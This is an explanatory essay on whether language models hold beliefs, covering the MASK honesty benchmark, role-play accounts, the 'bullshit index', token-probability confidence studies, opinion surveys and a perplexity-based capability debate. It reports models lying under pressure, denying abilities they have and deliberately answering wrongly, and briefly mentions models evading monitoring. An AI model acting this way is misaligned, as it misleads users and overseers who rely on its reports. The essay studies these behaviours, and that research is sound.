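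The remaining candidate for the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation, which philosophers call a virtual instance. But some services switch between models partway through a conversation, so the user would be talking to more than one believer. Chalmers therefore prefers to attribute beliefs to the thread, the whole conversation regardless of which models take part in it.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that anything persists through a conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the shared weights connect one step of the computation to the next, and that this is too little for a lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much more than the words. Llama 3 70B draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers, to predict the token after position 101. However, the same weights could recompute all those numbers from the transcript,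 so they may not add anything to what Birch already counts.

The reply is more convincing against the thread. If a service switches models, the new model can read the transcript but can't simply reuse the old model's internal vectors. Beckmann and Butlin think this favours the virtual instance.

Two other proposed candidates for what holds a belief are personas, the characters that a model takes on. One is a persona within a single conversation, and the other is a persona that the model can take on in many conversations. The evidence offered for them includes experiments in which training a model to write insecure code gave it a broadly "evil" persona on unrelated subjects. On these views, if a model plays a flat-Earther in a story, the belief that the Earth is flat could belong to that character, while the usual assistant believes the Earth is round.

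Smolin and Wilder show how to test some of these proposals. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate chains of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each chain. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which chain came before. Answers given after one chain also helped predict decisions made after another, but usually less well than answers given after the same chain did.

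Both the weights and the particular conversation matter. Which of them we call the believer may make little difference for a fact learned in training, such as the capital of Australia, but it can make a large difference for a conclusion the model reaches by reasoning, such as whether Jamie is the werewolf. The experiment didn't vary the persona, but researchers could give the 16 prompts to the same model in several roles. If each role had its own hidden numbers, and these stayed the same across conversations, that would support attributing beliefs to personas.

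## Sincerity and lying

If a language model has beliefs, its statements may not match them. A statement is truthful if it is true, and honest, or sincere, if the speaker believes it. Lying means asserting something one disbelieves in order to mislead. Someone who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is sincere but wrong. If the same person tells a rival that the capital is Canberra to make them lose a quiz, that is a lie, even though the statement is true.

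The probability of an output doesn't show whether it is truthful, sincere or a lie. Suppose that a model does believe that Canberra is the capital. Its possible outputs then include all four of these cases:

| | The model believes it | The model disbelieves it |
|---|---|---|
| **Probable** | "Canberra", in reply to a plain question | "Sydney", when the prompt asks for a wrong answer or the model writes the lines of a bad quiz contestant |
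| **Improbable** | "Australia's seat of government is the city of Canberra", or any answer that the developer has trained the model to withhold | "Perth", in reply to a plain question |

A model that follows instructions well might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.98 when the user asks for a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" This answer isn't a lie, because the user knows it is wrong. To identify a lie, a researcher needs evidence about what the model believes and whether it is trying to mislead anyone.

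### The MASK benchmark

Tests of truthfulness, such as counting how often a model repeats popular misconceptions, can't measure honesty, because a model that learns more facts will score higher even if it is just as prone to lie. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from truthfulness by comparing a model's statements under pressure with its statements without that pressure.

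Each of the 1,500 examples is about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to say something false, for instance by making it the spokesperson for an organisation with something to hide. The researchers ask a neutral question about the same proposition three times in separate conversations. If the answer is yes or no, they also ask two related questions. If all the replies agree, they count the answer as the model's belief.

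Another language model then classifies the position each reply takes. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie. Accuracy depends instead on whether the belief matches the truth. A model that consistently gives the poverty rate as below 5%, even under pressure, is honest but inaccurate. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

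Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the best-known ones, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, on 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most often, on 63.0%. GPT-4o lied on 44.5%. None of these models openly stated its belief in more than 46% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model avoided the question or had no consistent belief. Telling models to be honest helped only somewhat, raising Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points.

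Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Across 27 models, the amount of computation used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. The second figure is harder to interpret because the honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Suppose a model lies in 30 of 100 examples, states its belief in 40, and evades or has no consistent belief in the other 30, for a score of 70%. If its neutral answers became so erratic that 10 of the lies no longer contradicted a consistent belief, its score would rise to 80%.

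Small models give inconsistent answers more often, so this scoring favours them. In a forum post also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, the researchers report that other versions of the score gave slightly weaker but still negative correlations between honesty and scale. They are confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not that it gets worse.

### Later results

Newer models have made the pattern less clear. *Smarter Models Lie Less* finds that scores on the public MASK leaderboard correlate positively with scores on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 (0.52) and the general ability test LiveBench (0.47). *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tests seven newer models. Most fit the old trend, but two were much more honest than their training computation would predict.

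The developer's choices in post-training probably matter more to a model's honesty than its size does. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK* lists an honesty score of 95.3% for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning and 55.9% for an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of results published by Anthropic, lists 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

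Scores also depend heavily on what counts as a lie. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports results on a modified version of MASK. The later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses a version called MASK-Rectified, which does not count a reply as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role.

| Model | Version of the test | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Modified MASK | 43% |
| Grok 4.20 | Modified MASK | 27% |
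| Grok 4.5 | MASK-Rectified | 0.67% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.90% |

The model and the grading both changed between the second and third rows, so the fall from 27% to less than 1% could come from either. If it came mostly from the grading, most of the earlier "lies" were lines spoken in character. Grading the same replies both ways would show how much of the fall came from the grading.

### Is the neutral answer the belief?

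Asking the same question three times mainly tests whether one answer is very probable. Suppose a model samples its replies and answers "yes" to a neutral question with probability q. The probability that three replies agree is

q³ + (1 − q)³

This is 0.97 for q = 0.99, 0.73 for q = 0.9 and 0.37 for q = 0.7. The belief in MASK is therefore close to the model's most probable answer to a neutral prompt, provided that answer is probable enough. The two related questions make the test stricter, since a model that has only memorised a phrase may get them wrong.

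A neutral prompt also doesn't remove the effects of training. If a developer trained a model to deny some ability, the model would probably deny it all three times. The denial would count as the model's belief, and repeating it under pressure would count as honesty. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) mentions that models sometimes deny abilities they clearly have, though it is an open question whether the models are aware of this.

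The belief may also change between the two conversations. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when given strong contrary evidence or prompts close to a jailbreak. The prompt "Pretend you are Qwen" had a different effect. The researchers think the first prompt changed what Gemini believed about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was a sincere mistake, although it contradicts what Gemini says elsewhere.

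Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this by leaving out prompts that offer new evidence for the false claim. But about 27% of the examples have no neutral question, because the prompt itself supplies the facts. In one, the model plays a secret service agent at a facility under the White House after a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Saying "yes" counts as a lie. But the breach exists only in the story, so it is hard to say that the model believes it happened.

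A better test would estimate the belief from many different prompts. Smolin and Wilder criticise earlier work for treating the reply to a single prompt as the belief. Their method, which fits one hidden number to 16 prompts, could replace MASK's neutral questions and would also estimate how strong the belief was. Contradicting a belief held with a credence of 0.95 is much better evidence of lying than contradicting one held with a credence of 0.55.

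### Intent and role-play

Ren and colleagues include the intent to mislead in their definition of lying, but they don't check for it in each reply. They rely instead on prompts written so that a false statement would plausibly deceive someone. In some examples, the model continues a draft that contains falsehoods or writes disinformation on request. The user isn't deceived, though later readers might be. The model is then like a speechwriter who puts a false claim in a politician's speech. The speechwriter may be doing something wrong, but isn't personally asserting the claim.

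When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the White House prompt, it wrote a scene in which the agent snaps to attention, his face "a mask of professional calm", and assures the President that everything is secure. These stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. The Gemini models also rated most groups of MASK prompts as much less likely to occur in real use than prompts from real applications. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess the job of a prompt's author, it often answered that the person was an AI safety researcher. The researchers acknowledge that a model might not consider whether a prompt is realistic until someone asks.

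A model can also say something it disbelieves and admit to doing so. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Researchers who scored only the letter would record a deception, even though the model had revealed it in the same reply.

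Ren and colleagues have some evidence that GPT-4o can recognise its false statements. After it replied to a pressure prompt, they took it out of its role and asked whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive replies. This makes it less likely that the pressure changed GPT-4o's belief. But an actor would also say after the play that his lines were false, so the result doesn't distinguish lying from acting.

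### The role-play account

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that everything a base model writes is role-play. The model continues a text as some character might, with no "true authentic voice" behind the characters. On this view, the model can't assert a falsehood in good faith or deliberately deceive anyone, except in the sense that a character it plays can.

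Shanahan and colleagues argue that a language model never commits to one character. It keeps many possible characters open, and each new line of text rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and sticks to it. A language model that keeps no hidden notes can answer each question consistently without having picked anything. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers.

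The account still allows for different kinds of false statement, and Shanahan and colleagues suggest how to tell them apart:

- If the model is making something up, regenerating the reply produces many different answers.
- If it is playing an honest but misinformed character, the answers hardly vary. A model trained before the 2022 football World Cup might keep saying that France, the 2018 winner, is the current champion.
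- If it is playing a deceiver, the answers may also be stable in one conversation, but they change with what the listener knows. A dishonest car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. A researcher can expose the dealer by playing both buyers.

These tests don't depend on a theory of belief, so they are useful even to someone who rejects the rest of the account. MASK is similar to the third test because it compares answers to the same question in different situations.

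Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models. They say it is unclear how far it applies after post-training, when the distinction between the model and its characters may start to break down. A commercial assistant speaks in much the same voice across millions of conversations, and its developer offers it to the public as a source of information. One can therefore argue that the assistant is not just one character among many, and that users are entitled to hold it to what it says.

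There is some evidence for such a default speaker. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini models MASK prompts, then told the models they could stop role-playing and asked them to describe themselves. The models almost always identified themselves as Google's model, so the assistant seems to be what Gemini returns to after playing a role. But the experiment with Qwen shows that one line in a system prompt can change even the name this speaker gives, so the default is stable only within limits.

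A stable voice is enough for some kinds of accountability but not for sincerity. Passengers can rightly complain when a railway company's timetable is wrong, but nobody thinks the timetable is insincere. We can likewise demand that an assistant's statements be true, and blame its developer if they aren't, without deciding whether it believes anything. To call the assistant a liar, we would also need evidence that it is contradicting something it believes. Treating the model's output as role-play makes little difference to the harm. As Shanahan and colleagues point out, a user who sends real money to a fraudster's account has still lost it.

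### Indifference to truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished lying from what he called bullshit. A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit in this sense, even when it is correct, because ChatGPT's purpose is to produce text that resembles human writing.

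In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), Liang and colleagues proposed a way to measure this indifference:

bullshit index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's credence in each statement and whether it asserts the statement (1) or denies it (0). Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in two statements and 0.1 in two others. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because a consistent liar's statements also depend on its beliefs. If it asserts one statement from each pair and denies the other, r is 0 and the index is 1.

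Liang and colleagues found that training on human feedback significantly increased this indifference. But the index depends on how researchers measure belief. If they estimate it from the probability of an answer token, post-training can distort that probability too, and a change in the index might partly reflect the distortion.

Calibration and truth probes provide evidence that models have information about what is true, which counts against the simplest version of the indifference account. But a speaker can have this information and still be indifferent to it. A salesman may know every fault of a car and still say whatever sells it. Frankfurt's description would fit him as long as the faults made no difference to what he said.

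The important question is therefore whether the information affects the output, and that depends on the situation. In MASK, highly capable models generally answered more than 70% of the neutral questions correctly, so their answers must have depended largely on the facts. Under pressure, the same models often gave whatever answer suited the situation. It would be misleading to describe them as generally indifferent to truth or generally concerned with it.

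Researchers can shift this balance by changing the model's activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three methods of steering towards honesty raised the MASK score of Llama 3.3 70B from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%. The improvement was largest for well-known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller for invented statistics. Steering therefore affects whether the model contradicts its neutral answers. It might do so by strengthening a concern for truth, or by making the model less likely to play the role it was given.

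The indifference account fits best where the model has no relevant information. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it wasn't expressing a belief about the date, and it probably wasn't contradicting one either. By the definitions above, the dates were neither sincere nor lies. Regenerating the reply was enough to show that the model had made them up.

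## Judging claims that rest on token probabilities

People often back up a claim about what a chatbot believes with a token probability. These six questions, asked in order, help to work out how much of the claim the number supports:

1. Which wordings does the number cover, and at which token did someone read it?
2. Is the model a base model or a post-trained one, and did it reason before answering?
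3. Did the software leave out part of the distribution or rescale the rest?
4. Did anyone compare such probabilities with the right answers on similar questions?
5. Does the result hold when someone rewords or negates the question, or reorders the options?
6. Does it predict the model's other answers and choices?

Few claims based on token probabilities need every check. Predicting how often a model will produce a word requires only knowing exactly what the probability measures. Using the probability to warn of mistakes also requires an answer key. A claim that the model believes something requires rewording the question, reordering the options and checking whether the model's other choices fit that belief, because a belief about Sydney shouldn't depend on whether "Yes" is option A or option B.

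Published results often leave out details needed to judge these claims. Kim and Kang ask researchers to report the full prompt, where the answer starts, how they combined token probabilities, and what counted as a correct answer. On three of their four question sets, accepting only exact matches lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average. This stricter rule makes the same model, with the same confidence scores, look more overconfident.

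### Screenshots and favourite numbers

Suppose someone posts a screenshot to show that a chatbot is "97% sure" of something. If the percentage is part of the chatbot's reply, it is a confidence the model stated. A token probability normally comes from a developer's tool, and it is hard to interpret without the rest of the conversation, because the earlier text may contain reasoning that already gives the answer or an instruction to give it. With the full text and the settings, the screenshot supports only the claim that the program will continue with this token about 97 times in a hundred at this point.

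To claim that the answer is 97% likely to be right, someone would have to collect similar questions and check how often the model's answers are right when they have about the same probability. Ten answers are too few, because a model that is right only 75% of the time will still get all ten right about once in 18 tries. With a hundred answers, a model that is right 97% of the time would usually get at least 93 right, which a model that is right 75% of the time would almost never do.

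Another popular claim is that a chatbot has a favourite number, or thinks that coins land heads. The coin tests showed that a model can pick heads almost every time and still state the correct odds, so its picks are evidence of a habit, not of a belief about coins. If a model keeps choosing 42, one could similarly ask how much it would pay for ticket 42 and for ticket 17 in a fair lottery. If it gives both tickets the same price, it doesn't treat 42 as more likely to win, just as people who always play their birthday may know that it doesn't improve their chances.

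Wagner and Abend suggest that a better way to get a random choice from a model is to ask it to write out the probability of each option. A separate program can then make the draw.

### A token in second place

Some people search a model's less probable tokens for an opinion they think the developer has suppressed. Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Do you resent your developers? Answer Yes or No." The model gives "No" a probability of 0.98 and "Yes" 0.015, and the user presents the "Yes" as what the chatbot really thinks.

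Some token always ranks second, and after a yes-or-no question it will usually be the other permitted word. The user should therefore ask control questions, such as "Is Paris in Spain?" If "Yes" gets a probability of about 0.015 there too, the number is not evidence of resentment. The user could also ask "Are you grateful to your developers?", where hidden resentment should raise the probability of "No".

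Starting the reply with "Yes" and letting the model continue shows what the token would have led to, which may be something harmless like "Yes or no questions like this are hard for me to answer". But the model tends to write something that fits the "Yes" it was given. A resentful paragraph would then show how such a text is likely to continue, which the model could have learned from novels about robots.

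If the base model gives "Yes" a much higher probability than the post-trained model does, we can fairly say that post-training made this answer rarer. But the base model may have been predicting what a character would say, so the comparison can't show that an opinion existed before post-training or survived it. Better evidence would have to come from inside the model. For example, researchers could find a probe that passes tests on negated statements and show that steering along its direction changes the model's other answers.

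### "Inner doubts" about medical questions

Experts make similar claims with much better data. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to write the letter of its answer and then rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this rating with the letter's raw probability. They conclude that token probabilities are a promising way to gauge the models' "inner doubts".

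For each measure, they also chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. These are the results for six of the models. The last two columns give the share of right answers among those with a letter probability above and below the threshold:

| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, letter probability | Right above threshold | Right below threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
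| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 98% | 66% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 94% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 96% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 78% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 73% | 45% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 82% | 45% |

For all nine models, the letter probability ranked answers better than the model's stated confidence did. This is partly because the models nearly always gave confidence ratings above 80 and in multiples of 5, which produces many ties. GPT-3.5 typically gave a confidence of 100.

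GPT-4o was right on 89% of the questions, so about 110 of every 1,000 answers would be wrong. A reviewer who checked every answer below the letter threshold would read about 283 of the 1,000 and catch 96 of the errors. With the threshold for stated confidence, the reviewer would read about 384 and catch only 81. Both estimates are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers seem to have chosen the thresholds on the same questions they used to evaluate them.

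The letter probabilities were much less useful as literal probabilities. GPT-4o's threshold rounds to 100%, so an answer with a letter probability of 0.97 falls below it, in the group that was right only 66% of the time, though answers close to the threshold were probably right more often. All nine models tended to be overconfident. On the Brier score, which also depends on calibration, GPT-4o's letter probability was barely better than its stated confidence (0.09 compared with 0.10).

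The study does well on the first four questions of the test. The researchers read the probability at the answer letter, used post-trained models that answered without reasoning first, left the probabilities unadjusted, and compared them with an answer key. They also tried other prompts, a higher temperature, and exams in Chinese and French. The ranking mostly held up, but on questions from mainland China the AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. A hospital that had checked these models only in English would not have known that their probabilities barely help to identify wrong answers in Chinese.

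Bentegeac and colleagues did not check the effect of reordering the options or negating the questions, or test whether the letter probability predicts anything else the model says or does. They suggest that the probability is concentrated on one letter when the model knows the answer and spreads out when it doubts. Their data fit this, but they would look the same if the probability spread out whenever two options sounded equally plausible in a medical text. A reviewer needs only the finding that, on this exam, a right answer had a higher letter probability than a wrong one 70% to 87% of the time.

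The study also complicates Wagner and Abend's advice to have models write out their probabilities, because here the written numbers were clearly worse at predicting errors. Even if asking for a probability is sounder in principle, a user who can check both measures should use whichever predicts errors better.

### Opinion surveys scored by letter

Unlike a medical exam, an opinion survey has no answer key. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues turned Pew Research Center survey questions into a multiple-choice test for language models, called OpinionQA. They rescaled the probabilities of the option letters to sum to 1, treated the result as the model's distribution of opinion, and compared it with the distribution of people's answers. Durmus and colleagues scored opinions on public issues in the same way. Scherrer and colleagues, who studied moral beliefs, instead matched the models' written replies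 to the options.

The most probable answer letter often differs from the answer an instruction-tuned model writes, partly because some models decline to answer. According to Wang and colleagues, Santurkar and colleagues left "Refused" out of the possible answers when they scored the letters. Llama 2 7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, but an evaluator who looked only at the letters would still have recorded a moral judgment for each one.

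In *Questioning the survey responses of large language models* (2023), Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner found that models tend to choose the option labelled "A", whatever it says, and that changing the order of the options changes their answers. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 0.8 when it is option A and 0.4 when it is option B, with "disagree" as the only alternative. Averaged over the two orders, "agree" gets 0.6 and the letter A gets 0.7. The label then affects the answer more than the opinion does, and a survey that used only one order would report "agree" or "disagree" depending on which order it used.

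Averaging over different orders of the options removes this bias, but the result can be misread. If a model always gives A a probability of 0.7 and B 0.3, regardless of their content, "agree" will average 0.5, which looks the same as an evenly divided view on the issue.

Wang and colleagues, who counted only the most probable letter as the model's choice, also measured how much the order mattered. They computed the entropy of the choices over ten shuffled versions of each OpinionQA question, which is zero if the model picks the same opinion every time and rises as the choices spread out. These are the results for the three Llama 2 models, with a plain instruction and with a sample question that ends in "Answer: C":

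| Model | Letter, plain | Written answer, plain | Letter, with sample | Written answer, with sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.19 | 0.41 | 1.33 | 0.76 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.14 | 0.43 | 1.32 | 0.78 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.62 | 0.43 | 1.25 | 0.71 |

The sample question doubled the entropy of the largest model's letter choices. A model that keeps choosing "C" because of the sample will express a different opinion each time the options change order. When the researchers changed the sample to "Answer: A/B/C", which Santurkar and colleagues had also used, more of the choices went to A and B. These models' written answers were more stable than their letter choices, though some of that stability may come from refusals, which don't depend on the order of the options. For Mixtral 8x7B, another model in the comparison, the written answers were less stable than the letter choices.

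If the model still chooses the same opinion after these checks, researchers can say that it tends to select that opinion in surveys of this form. They would need evidence from its advice, essays or decisions on the same issue to show that it holds the opinion more generally.

A comparison like the one by Santurkar and colleagues might also show that a model's probabilities match the public's answers, with 0.6 on "agree" when 60% of Americans agree. Wagner and Abend cite Sorensen and colleagues, who call this distributional pluralism and treat it as one possible aim for language models. Such a model would predict the survey well, but that wouldn't mean it is 60% convinced, since a pollster could predict the same result without having any opinion on the matter.

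### Surprisal read as belief

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a probability, or the logprob with its sign reversed. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. To test what a model has learned about grammar, linguists compare its surprisal on two sentences that differ in one feature. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (Katz, March 2026) extended this method to rating scales.

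In one of the prompts, Katz asks how strongly a statement expresses a cause, on a scale from 1 to 5, and ends with "Rating:". He measures the surprisal of each number as the next token and takes the number with the lowest surprisal as the model's preferred rating. To measure uncertainty, he rescales the probabilities of the five numbers so that they sum to 1 and computes their entropy. As with the forecasts about a hundred readers, the rescaled probabilities don't show the original total, which may have been small.

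Katz tested four versions of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 14 billion parameters, on several tasks. One task was to judge, true or false, whether each of 100 statements expressed a causal relationship, and 37 did. The 14-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model was right 77% of the time. The smallest model was right 53% of the time, worse than the 63% it would have got by always answering "False". When Katz used rating scales for the same statements, the smallest model's preferred rating was on the correct side of the midpoint 80.5% of the time. The two ways of scoring may not be equally strict, but someone who reads surprisal as belief would have to decide which result shows what the model believes.

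In another task, Katz paired 30 figurative passages with literal ones that shared some of the same phrases. In one pair, words "hung in the air" in the figurative passage and a banner did in the literal one. The 14-billion-parameter base model rated the figurative passage higher in 95% of comparisons on a five-point scale, but in 70% on a nine-point scale. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 80% to 90%. A belief that one passage is more figurative than another shouldn't depend on how many points the scale has.

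Low entropy was not a reliable sign of a right answer. The smallest model gave "bug" the lowest possible score for both technology and ecology, with low entropy, whether the sentence was about software or an insect. In early tests with "Yes" and "No" as the options, "No" always had the lower surprisal, even when "Yes" seemed to be right.

Katz describes some of the results in terms of what the models believe, but warns against taking this literally. He writes that surprisal strictly measures "the probability assigned to tokens given context and nothing more", and recommends reading the results as learned statistical associations. He also speculates that surprisal might give more direct access to a model's implicit beliefs than its written answers do, but he did not compare the two on the same tasks. His data support the claim that the larger models' ratings often separate figurative from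 literal passages, and causal statements from others, though how well they do so depends on the prompt and the scale.

### Uses that hold up

Token probabilities are a good way to decide which answers a person should check first, as the medical study shows. Only the order of the answers matters for this use, so the probabilities don't need to be calibrated. Katz suggests that researchers who label survey responses with a model could use high entropy to find the cases that a person needs to read. He advises having people verify the results whenever the stakes are high.

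Token probabilities can also show when a model is likely to be wrong, if someone has checked them on cases with a similar subject and prompt. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted after one prompt did not carry over to another, and they recommend setting any threshold in the context where people will use it. A threshold for a model's own answers may not suit answers from elsewhere. When they scored pairs of answers to the same question after the same prompt, the answer the model had generated with that prompt got a token score 0.19 higher on average than the one it had generated with a different prompt. A program that flags every answer with a low score would therefore flag too many of the answers from elsewhere.

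A third sound use is to compare language models as predictors of text. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ ln P(wi | w1, ..., wi−1))

where the sum runs over the n tokens of a text that the model didn't see in training. A perplexity of 1 would mean perfect prediction. If every token has a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

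Comparing models by their average logprob per token is only fair if they split the text into tokens in the same way. Suppose two models each give a text a total logprob of −100, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their averages are −1 and −1.25, so the second looks worse although it predicted the text equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens avoids this.

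*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing the model with the lower perplexity, meaning the better predictor, doesn't always select the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6. The other is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.8. Their perplexities are 1.74 and 1.65. The more accurate model scores worse because the probability it gives its answers is well below its accuracy.

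### Perplexity as a yardstick for capability

In late 2026, perplexity became part of a debate about how fast companies should develop AI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers use it to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. He also published the company's figures going back to GPT-3.5. According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI measured them on its internal source code, where GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity, or average surprisal per token, of about 0.99. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.7.

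The figures describe models after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, despite being almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

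Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using it as the basis for a limit. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), summarises them:

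- It misses what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 compared with 149, so a limit on loss would stop the less capable model first.
- Developers could evade the limit by changing their training in ways that worsen the number without weakening the model.
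- A limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of behaviour that people did not intend.

Kaplan would also track the model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree about how to measure capability, and neither argument depends on whether models have beliefs. Perplexity is an average over a large amount of text, so it can't show what a model believes about any one subject. Two models could have the same perplexity on OpenAI's source code while one gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia and the other gives "Canberra".
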